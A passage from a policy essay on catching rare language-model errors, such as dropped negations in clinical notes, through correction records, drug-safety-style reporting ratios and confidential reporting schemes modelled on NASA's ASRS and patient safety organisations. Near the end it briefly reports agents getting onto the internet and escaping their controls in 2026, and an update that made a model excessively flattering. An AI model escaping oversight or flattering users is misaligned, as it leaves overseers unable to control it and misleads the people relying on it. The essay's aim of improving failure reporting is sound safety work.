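Rare flaws are also hard to count. Each of the three studies used about 250,000 conversations. If one conversation in 20,000 contained a dropped negation, such a sample would include only 12 or 13. With a minimum cluster size of 50, the tool would discard them even if it had grouped them perfectly. A million conversations would contain about 50 and cost less than $500 to analyse, so the minimum, which protects privacy, is a bigger obstacle than the expense. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially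 in future studies.

Anthropic has reason to be careful about privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that Clio's layers of privacy protection can fail. The tests used a local copy of Clio and invented medical chats. However, an outside team that Anthropic asked to audit the data from the three studies could not identify any users.

Newer systems add random noise so that including or leaving out one conversation barely changes the results, a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. *Urania* (2025) applies this to summaries that it builds from keywords, and Google used the method to study requests for AI images in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) combines such a guarantee with sealed hardware, so that the company running the service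 never sees individual conversations. The noise also tends to hide failures that appear in only a handful of conversations, so these systems suit common problems better than rare ones.

Logs also leave out much of what happens to a model's output. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers, as did the 2026 studies, so most of the hospitals and law firms in the running example are missing. Including them is technically possible, since Anthropic has used data from its business interface to estimate how often Claude succeeds at tasks. But even complete logs would seldom include corrections, because doctors make them in other programs, and the developer has no logs of open-weight models that hospitals run themselves.

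Automatically comparing every summary with its transcript would help, but it would raise many false alarms. Suppose a checker catches 90% of dropped negations and wrongly flags 1% of good summaries. In a month of 200,000 tasks, it would flag nine real failures and about 2,000 good summaries. If the deployers' software also showed which flagged sentences doctors had changed, reviewing only those would eliminate most of the false alarms. If doctors changed 95% of the real failures and, for other reasons, 1% of the good sentences, about nine real failures and 20 false alarms would remain, few enough for someone to read in an afternoon.

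### From a count to a signal

Twelve corrections of the same kind may indicate a shared flaw, or they may be the normal number for a busy group of deployers. Drug-safety agencies have the same difficulty because they often don't know how many people took a medicine. One of their standard tools, the proportional reporting ratio, compares a side effect's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about other drugs.

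For AI, the drug becomes a model and the side effect becomes a type of failure. Let *a* be the number of recorded fixes of that failure on the suspect model and *b* the number of other fixes on it. Let *c* and *d* be the same two numbers for all other models. The ratio is

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

A ratio of 1 means that the failure makes up the same share of both sets of records. A common rule in drug safety flags a combination for review if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. The last condition tests whether the difference could easily be due to chance.

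Suppose the 200 deployers in the running example also use other models, and they pool six months of records. They would see about 60 dropped negations on the flawed model and fix 57. If they recorded about a fifth of those fixes, they would add 12 to the pool. The other counts below are also invented, and cover only fixes that somebody marked as potentially harmful.

| Deployers | Flawed model, negation restored | Flawed model, other fixes | Other models, negation restored | Other models, other fixes | PRR |
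|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 3 | 47 | 1 | 79 | 4.8 |
| Surgeries | 4 | 66 | 1 | 99 | 5.7 |
| Insurers | 2 | 38 | 2 | 118 | 3.0 |
| Law firms | 3 | 37 | 2 | 98 | 3.8 |
| All | 12 | 188 | 6 | 394 | 4.0 |

In the pooled records, restored negations make up 6% of fixes on the flawed model (12 of 200) and 1.5% on the others (6 of 400), a ratio of 4. The chi-squared statistic is 7.8 (with the usual correction for small numbers), so the combination passes all three tests. None of the four groups would have passed alone, because their chi-squared statistics are all below 2, even though their ratios look high. The pooled ratio is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 10.

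A high ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove a flaw. If analysts tested 100 types of failure on each of ten model versions, chance alone would give roughly 20 of the 1,000 combinations a chi-squared above 4 in the direction that suggests a flaw. The other two conditions would remove some of these.

Microsoft used similar reasoning on crash reports. One set of crashes seemed to come from part of Windows, but 96% of the affected computers were running the same driver from another company. The driver was far less common on computers that reported other errors. Microsoft contacted the company, which found a bug in its code. This is good evidence that comparing shares in this way can reveal a hidden cause in software. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on corrections of language models.

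### Why reports need a number of uses

The ratio can change when the flaw does not. Suppose an update makes the flawed model invent blood pressures, and doctors record 400 extra fixes. Restored negations are now 12 of 600 fixes, or 2%, and the ratio falls from 4 to 1.3, even though the model drops as many negations as before. If the developer instead repairs half of the model's other faults, the ratio rises to about 8 and the dropped negation appears to be getting worse. If every developer's model drops negations equally often, as research on correlated errors suggests is possible, the ratio stays near 1.

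Knowing how often people used each model would prevent these mistakes. In six months, the deployers run 1.2 million tasks on the flawed model, so they record one restored negation per 100,000 tasks. If they run 2.4 million tasks on the other models, the rate for those models is one per 400,000, and the flawed model looks four times as bad. But if they run only 600,000 tasks on the other models, both rates are one per 100,000. In that case the flawed model is no worse at negations than the rest, and its ratio is high only because it makes fewer mistakes of other kinds.

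Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates from their registry for this reason. They also show how much a catalogue can depend on who publishes. Of the 336 events in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% caused real harm. The share rises to 31% without the largest source, a security researcher's website, and to 40% without the ten largest.

A monthly count of tasks for each model version would be one of the easiest figures for a deployer to share, because it contains nothing about patients or clients. Dividing the number of recorded fixes by this count still wouldn't give the failure rate, because some failures are never recorded. In the example, the model drops a negation once in 20,000 tasks, which is five times the recorded rate. To find out how many failures are missing from the records, somebody has to check outputs whether or not anyone complained about them.

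### Everyone, a random sample or a few sites

At a minute each, checking 10,000 outputs a month would take about 170 hours, roughly one full-time job. The checkers could take a random 5% of the outputs from all 200 deployers, or every output from ten deployers, which public-health agencies would call sentinel sites. On average, either method would find one dropped negation every two months, so finding five would take ten months. If software captured every fix at every deployer, finding five would take about two weeks.

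Full capture is therefore by far the best way to detect a rare flaw, provided that the software works and people use it. Microsoft's system also suggests a way to keep full capture practical. It collected detailed evidence from only a sample of crashes and, for most of the rest, just added one to a count. Deployers could likewise send a label for every correction and the text for a few.

Random samples are more useful for measuring common failures and noticing when they change. In its June report on how people use Claude at work, Anthropic (2026) describes a system that samples conversations every day, which lets it study patterns by day and hour. A daily sample could show that corrections had doubled the day after a new version came out. But whoever checks the sample wasn't at the consultation and may not be able to tell whether the patient said yes or no.

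At a sentinel site, the checker can ask the doctor, and the site can measure what share of fixes reaches the pool. If ten sites made 500 potentially harmful corrections in a year and the pool received 100 of them, the capture rate would be 20%. The 12 restored negations in the pool would then represent about 60 fixes, close to the true figure of 57. However, sites that volunteer for close study may record more than others.

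Sentinel sites can also miss a flaw. If the model dropped negations only in a note template that 20 of the 200 deployers used, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of ten randomly chosen sites used it. It is probably best to collect labels from everyone and use a few sites to estimate how many labels are missing. No study seems to have compared these methods on AI corrections, so the choice rests on arithmetic and on experience with tracking crashes and diseases.

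### Reproducing the failure and removing the fixes

Once the counts point to a flaw, the developer has to show that it exists. If the deployers kept the original requests, the developer can run them again, but one attempt is rarely enough. If a request fails in 1% of runs, 20 attempts would miss the problem 82% of the time, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A developer that can't reproduce the problem in a few tries has therefore learned very little about whether it exists.

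Reproducing a failure doesn't always reveal its cause. Ezell and colleagues recount how an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model excessively flattering. The problem was easy to see, but OpenAI could only suggest that several training changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly. A developer may therefore have to try a repair without being sure why the model fails. It should also test the repair on failures it kept out of the new training, in case the model has learned only the examples it was trained on.

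Microsoft judged its repairs by whether reports fell. This is less reliable for AI, because reports would also fall if deployers added filters or grew tired of reporting. A filter can provide better evidence of whether a repair worked if the deployer leaves it in place after the repair and counts how often it triggers. Prompt instructions produce no such count, so the deployer would have to run the repaired model on stored requests with and without the instruction.

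Deployers have good reasons to remove local fixes that are no longer needed. Filters delay good summaries, and long prompts cost money and can interfere with a new model. But removing a fix too early brings the failure back, as Anthropic found with its own workaround in August 2025.

As a rough rule, if a filter finds no failures in *n* tasks, the failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, assuming the filter would have caught any that occurred. To show that dropped negations had become at least ten times rarer, from one in 20,000 tasks to fewer than one in 200,000, deployers would need 600,000 tasks without one. The 200 deployers together would reach that number in three months, while one deployer alone would need 50 years.

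## Who should receive the records, and why organisations would share them

Even if software records a doctor's correction automatically, the hospital still has to decide whether to share the record with anyone outside. By then the doctor has fixed the draft, so the hospital already has most of the benefit it can expect. Sharing the record would mainly help other organisations, and it could cause trouble for the hospital.

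### What a deployer gains from reporting

Suppose that each of the 200 deployers in the running example would save $5 a month on checking if the developer fixed the dropped negation, and that one more report would bring the fix forward by a month. The report would save the group $1,000, but the deployer that files it would save only $5. If filing takes $80 of staff time, the earlier estimate for an American hospital, the group comes out $920 ahead but the reporting deployer loses $75, so each deployer would rather wait for another to report.

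Making reports easier to file solves only part of the problem. At $60 an hour, a one-minute report costs $1 to file, which is less than the $5 it saves. But a one-in-10,000 chance that the report will cost the deployer $1 million in a lawsuit adds $100 to the expected cost. The $5 and the odds are invented, but a small legal risk can easily outweigh the time saved by a well-designed form.

A record of failures creates legal risk because it documents what the deployer knew. If a hospital has a file of 40 cases in which the software left a word such as "not" out of a note and the word was restored, and the next such error injures a patient, the patient's lawyer will ask why the hospital kept using the software. Reports can also expose trade secrets, such as the standing instructions that make one company's note-writing product better than another's. And they can contain private details about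 patients or clients that a hospital or law firm may have no right to share.

### Four possible recipients

A deployer could send its records to the model's developer, an independent confidential body, an industry group or a regulator.

| Recipient | What it can see | What it can compel | What the reporter risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own customers' reports and, for models it hosts, its logs | Changes to its own model, but little from customers beyond what contracts allow | Giving private data or product secrets to a supplier that may ignore the report |
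| Independent confidential body | Voluntary reports about any developer's models | Nothing | A leak, or a court that doesn't uphold the promised confidentiality |
| Industry group | Whatever members agree to share | Only what its membership terms allow | Showing weaknesses to competitors, and possible antitrust trouble |
| Regulator | Whatever the law requires, plus voluntary reports | Reports, records and sometimes repairs | Penalties, publicity and lawsuits |

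Only the developer can both rerun the faulty request and change the model. But it receives reports only about its own models, and it has a commercial interest in treating each failure as a one-off. If it sets a report aside, nobody else will know, much as nobody outside Babcock & Wilcox knew about Dunn's memo.

A regulator, by contrast, can compare developers and force them to act. Bommasani and colleagues point out that existing agencies could often act on reports about AI without new AI-specific powers. But a regulator's powers also give people a reason not to tell it about their problems, as the American aviation regulator recognised in the 1970s.

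### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975, a few months after the crash of TWA Flight 514. It soon asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to receive the reports instead. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage trust in the programme. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA still helps pay for it.

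NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen every report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and choose which ones need a full analysis. Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, so an analyst can phone to clarify something. NASA then returns the strip with a time stamp, as a receipt, and keeps no copy. It removes identifying details from the account and eventually destroys the original report.

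The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that the agency will not ask NASA for reporters' identities or use the reports to punish anyone. Crimes and accidents are exceptions, and NASA passes those reports on with the names included. The FAA can also still act if it learns of a violation from another source. In that case it may record the violation but will waive any fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

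- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

This protection has limits. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, an article by a law firm, describes a case in which a pilot lost the waiver because the conduct, though not deliberate, wasn't inadvertent either. The receipt still works as free insurance, which gives pilots a private reason to report.

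Aviation safety reports to NASA rose from about 400 a month in the early years to 11,992 in June 2026, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). That month, NASA issued 35 alerts to organisations that could correct hazards. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert still have some use, because NASA publishes a selection in a public database and draws on them for research and a monthly newsletter.

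Some alerts lead to simple repairs. Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge after an alert about confusing taxiway markings. After another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and promised to correct them. NASA also credits the system with contributing to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents these changes prevented.

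NASA can't order anyone to make a change, though. Its August 2026 newsletter quoted an air traffic controller who had watched a small aircraft cross the path of a jet approaching Teterboro, near New York. The controller pleaded for the airspace to be redesigned, writing that "Controllers have been screaming about this for years". NASA could publish the warning and pass it on, but only the FAA could redesign the airspace.

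The reports also can't show how often something happens. The FAA advises against using them to work out distributions or trends. NASA doesn't verify most accounts, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far turbulence made their aircraft drop. People also differ in how readily they report. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall is weak evidence of a change in safety. The FAA still considers the reports very effective for finding hazards to study by other means.

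A waiver is valuable to pilots because they often report their own mistakes, but a doctor who restores a missing "not" has done nothing wrong and has no penalty to escape. The organisation carries most of the legal risk, so an equivalent for AI would have to protect the organisation.

Destroying the original report would also remove the evidence that an AI developer needs most. Before returning the reporter's details, an independent body could ask the hospital to keep the original request and rerun it, or to invent an example that produces the same error. The developer could then investigate without learning which hospital had the problem or seeing a real patient's words.

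### Confidential reporting by hospitals

In the United States, a 2005 law already protects hospitals that report safety events to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), a private or public body that analyses the reports and advises its members. The law keeps these reports confidential and, with limited exceptions, out of court. It doesn't protect medical records or other original information, which an injured patient's lawyer can still seek.

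In a 2019 HHS OIG study, 80% of hospitals that worked with a PSO said its feedback had helped prevent further events. This was the hospitals' own opinion, but it suggests they got something in return for reporting.

Pooling reports nationally has gone much worse. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) counted 108 PSOs in 2023. Of the 74 that answered a survey, 44 worked with hospitals, and only three of those sent data to the national database in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one PSO told the inspector general that it collects 500,000 a year.

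The inspector general attributes this partly to cost. The database accepts data only in a standard format, which about half of the PSOs that work with hospitals use. The others would have to convert their data, and experts said the analyses that came back were too general to justify the effort. AHRQ, the federal agency that oversees the programme, can't require PSOs to take part. PSOs face the same incentives as a single deployer, because each would have to prepare and send its data while most of the benefit would go to others.

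The other main reason was mistrust. State courts have disagreed about what the law protects, and some hospitals feared that the health department would punish them for events they sent to the database. The inspector general interviewed only five PSOs, four hospitals and some experts, so it's unclear how common these fears are. But in an earlier survey, from 2019, about a quarter of the hospitals working with PSOs reported that uncertainty about the legal protections was a problem.

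Splitting reports among PSOs could hide a rare AI flaw. Suppose all 200 deployers in the running example are hospitals. The median PSO in the survey worked with 47 hospitals. At the reporting rates used earlier, a PSO of that size would wait about 23 months for five reports of the dropped negation, compared with 5.5 months for a pool of all 200.

The inspector general recommends considering federated queries, which pool data without collecting it in one place. Each hospital runs the same query on its own records and sends back only the result. For example, each could count how many times its doctors had restored a "no" or "not" that a particular model version left out of a note. When HHS OIG last updated its records in 2026, AHRQ had clarified how it protects the data but had not yet carried out the recommendation on new technology.

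In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry coalition, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to treat harm and near misses involving AI like other safety events, recording them internally and, where appropriate, sending versions without identifying details to a PSO or a similar independent body that can look for patterns. Its examples include unsafe recommendations and a sharp drop in performance after an update. A dropped negation that a doctor catches would clearly qualify as such an event.

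The guidance also tells hospitals to set up a process for reporting adverse events and "ongoing errors" to their leaders and vendors. Reports need to go to both a PSO and the vendor, because a PSO can warn other hospitals but can't repair a model, and a vendor may repair its product without warning anyone. If another company trained the underlying model, the vendor would still have to forward the report to that company.

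The guidance is voluntary. 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification* reports that the Joint Commission has since launched a certification programme for the responsible use of AI, which is also voluntary. There seems to be no published count of the AI events hospitals have reported this way, or of any resulting changes to models. For now, this reporting route is the closest thing AI has to ASRS, but it covers only healthcare and depends on PSOs that rarely share their data nationally.

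### Disclosing flaws to developers

Software security has a different tradition, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a vulnerability tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the details. OpenAI's warning to the maker of its server software followed this practice.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes adapting it to general-purpose AI. The paper recommends standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at developers that accept more than security bugs, and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. It also recommends shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect. This infrastructure would help when several developers' models have the same flaw, which research on correlated errors suggests may be common. A researcher who found dropped negations in one model could send a single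 report, and the other developers could test their own models.

This approach works best for people who set out to find flaws and have time to document them. A doctor between appointments won't write such a report. Someone at the hospital, the vendor or an independent body would have to turn a group of similar corrections into a report.

### What developers tell one another

The main arrangement among developers is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients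 may use the information only for safety and security.

The forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it doesn't describe any. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) also found the details of how companies used the agreement unclear. Companies have good reasons not to publish ways of attacking their models, but without more detail outsiders can't judge what the agreement has achieved.

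The Hugging Face incident gives one reason for doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic had both belonged to the agreement for more than a year when an OpenAI team saw agents getting onto the internet in May 2026. Yet Anthropic began its own search only in July, after OpenAI had disclosed the breach publicly. There may have been private warnings that neither company has mentioned. If there weren't, it was probably because the people at OpenAI who saw the early signs didn't recognise their importance. Companies can share a warning under an agreement like this only if their staff recognise that there is something to warn about.

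The dropped negation probably falls outside the agreement. The forum keeps the scope narrow so that information goes to teams that can use it, and it focuses on the most serious risks of advanced AI. That is sensible for six companies exchanging sensitive material, but it leaves out ordinary failures that affect many deployers.

Industry groups can pool ordinary reports too. ACSF, a safety foundation for business aviation, collects confidential reports from flight crews. It found that altitude errors and aircraft coming too close together made up about 32% of reports in each of three years (ACSF, 2026). It considers the data good for deciding where to direct attention, but not for measuring how much the risk has changed. An AI industry group would also struggle to measure changes in risk unless its members shared how many tasks they ran.

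Sharing among competitors can also raise antitrust questions. Telling a rival that a certain kind of sentence makes models drop negations is unlikely to harm customers, but exchanging prices, customer lists or release dates could, because it might help companies avoid competing. An agreement to release no new models until every company had repaired the flaw would be harder still to defend, even if the motive were safety. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its legal and technical arrangements to comply with antitrust law, and the limits on how members may use information presumably help.

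An independent body could reduce the risk further by collecting each company's reports separately and sending back only a description of the flaw and a test for it. This would also protect deployers such as hospitals and law firms, which may be as reluctant as developers to show their failures to rivals.

Public databases avoid the problem because anyone can read them, but they contain much less. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2025) notes that the few independent databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news and other published reports. Ezell and colleagues add that such sources leave out sensitive evidence, such as an agent's written reasoning or browsing history. Researchers have used these databases for useful work on harms that became public, but the databases seldom include corrected drafts.

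### Ways to make reporting worthwhile

The most obvious remedy for legal risk is a safe harbour. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting AI developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a bond before joining and get it back in instalments if they participate in good faith. The bond would give them a financial reason to keep reporting, but someone would have to judge good faith, and a wealthy developer might rather lose the money than report.

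Critics object that protection can hide negligence. Experts at one patient safety group told the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services that hospitals may report events to patient safety organisations just to hide them from patients and families. The inspector general did not establish whether this happens. The FAA's conditions exclude deliberate violations, crimes and accidents from protection. This deals with the worst abuses, but each condition also makes people less certain that they are protected.

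For AI failures, a reasonable compromise would protect the report and any analysis of it but leave the original drafts and logs available to courts. The hospital that restored missing negations in 40 drafts would still run some risk, because a lawyer could find those drafts, but reporting them would not add to it. Removing the risk entirely would mean hiding evidence from an injured patient, and getting more reports does not justify that.

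Contracts can help without a new law. The Joint Commission guidance advises hospitals to decide who will monitor an AI tool when they buy it, and to limit how vendors may use their data. A contract could also require the vendor to reply to each report by a certain date, forward it to the model's developer and warn other customers. But a small surgery has little power to negotiate, and a contract with the vendor doesn't bind the developer. Large hospital groups could insist on these terms first, which might make them standard for everyone else.

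Feedback gives reporters something in return, and hospital staff often said they lacked it. In anaesthesia, feedback to the whole profession seems to have changed practice. According to APSF's *The Anesthesia Incident Reporting System (AIRS)*, reports drew attention to a complication of ERCP, a procedure that uses a flexible camera to reach the bile ducts, and doctors changed the gas they used. The article suggests that the complication may have become rarer, because few reports have arrived in the past ten years. This is weak evidence, since people may have stopped reporting a familiar problem.

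Recipients could offer early warnings about other organisations' failures to anyone who contributes reports. In the running example, a deployer would have a selfish reason to join if it valued those warnings more than the effort of reporting. But withholding warnings from non-members would leave their patients exposed. A fairer version would send urgent warnings to everyone and give detailed comparisons only to contributors. Somebody would also have to pay for the staff time that replies and warnings take.

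Mandatory reporting works even when organisations gain nothing from reporting, but the Frontier Model Forum argues that rules with broad triggers would discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily. It wants near-miss reporting to be voluntary, while GovAI wants it to be compulsory. The forum's members have an interest in avoiding such rules because they would have to comply with them, but the hospitals that withheld data for fear of punishment lend its argument some support.

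The better answer may depend on who holds the information. A few large developers have the capacity to report that an agent escaped its controls, and the voluntary agreement didn't visibly spread that warning in 2026. Requiring a report for every corrected sentence would be unworkable, but a law could require developers and vendors to accept reports from hospitals and law firms, answer them and pass them along the supply chain. Matias and Zhang also call for strong standards on conflicts of interest, which a developer has whenever it decides whether to investigate a complaint about its own model.
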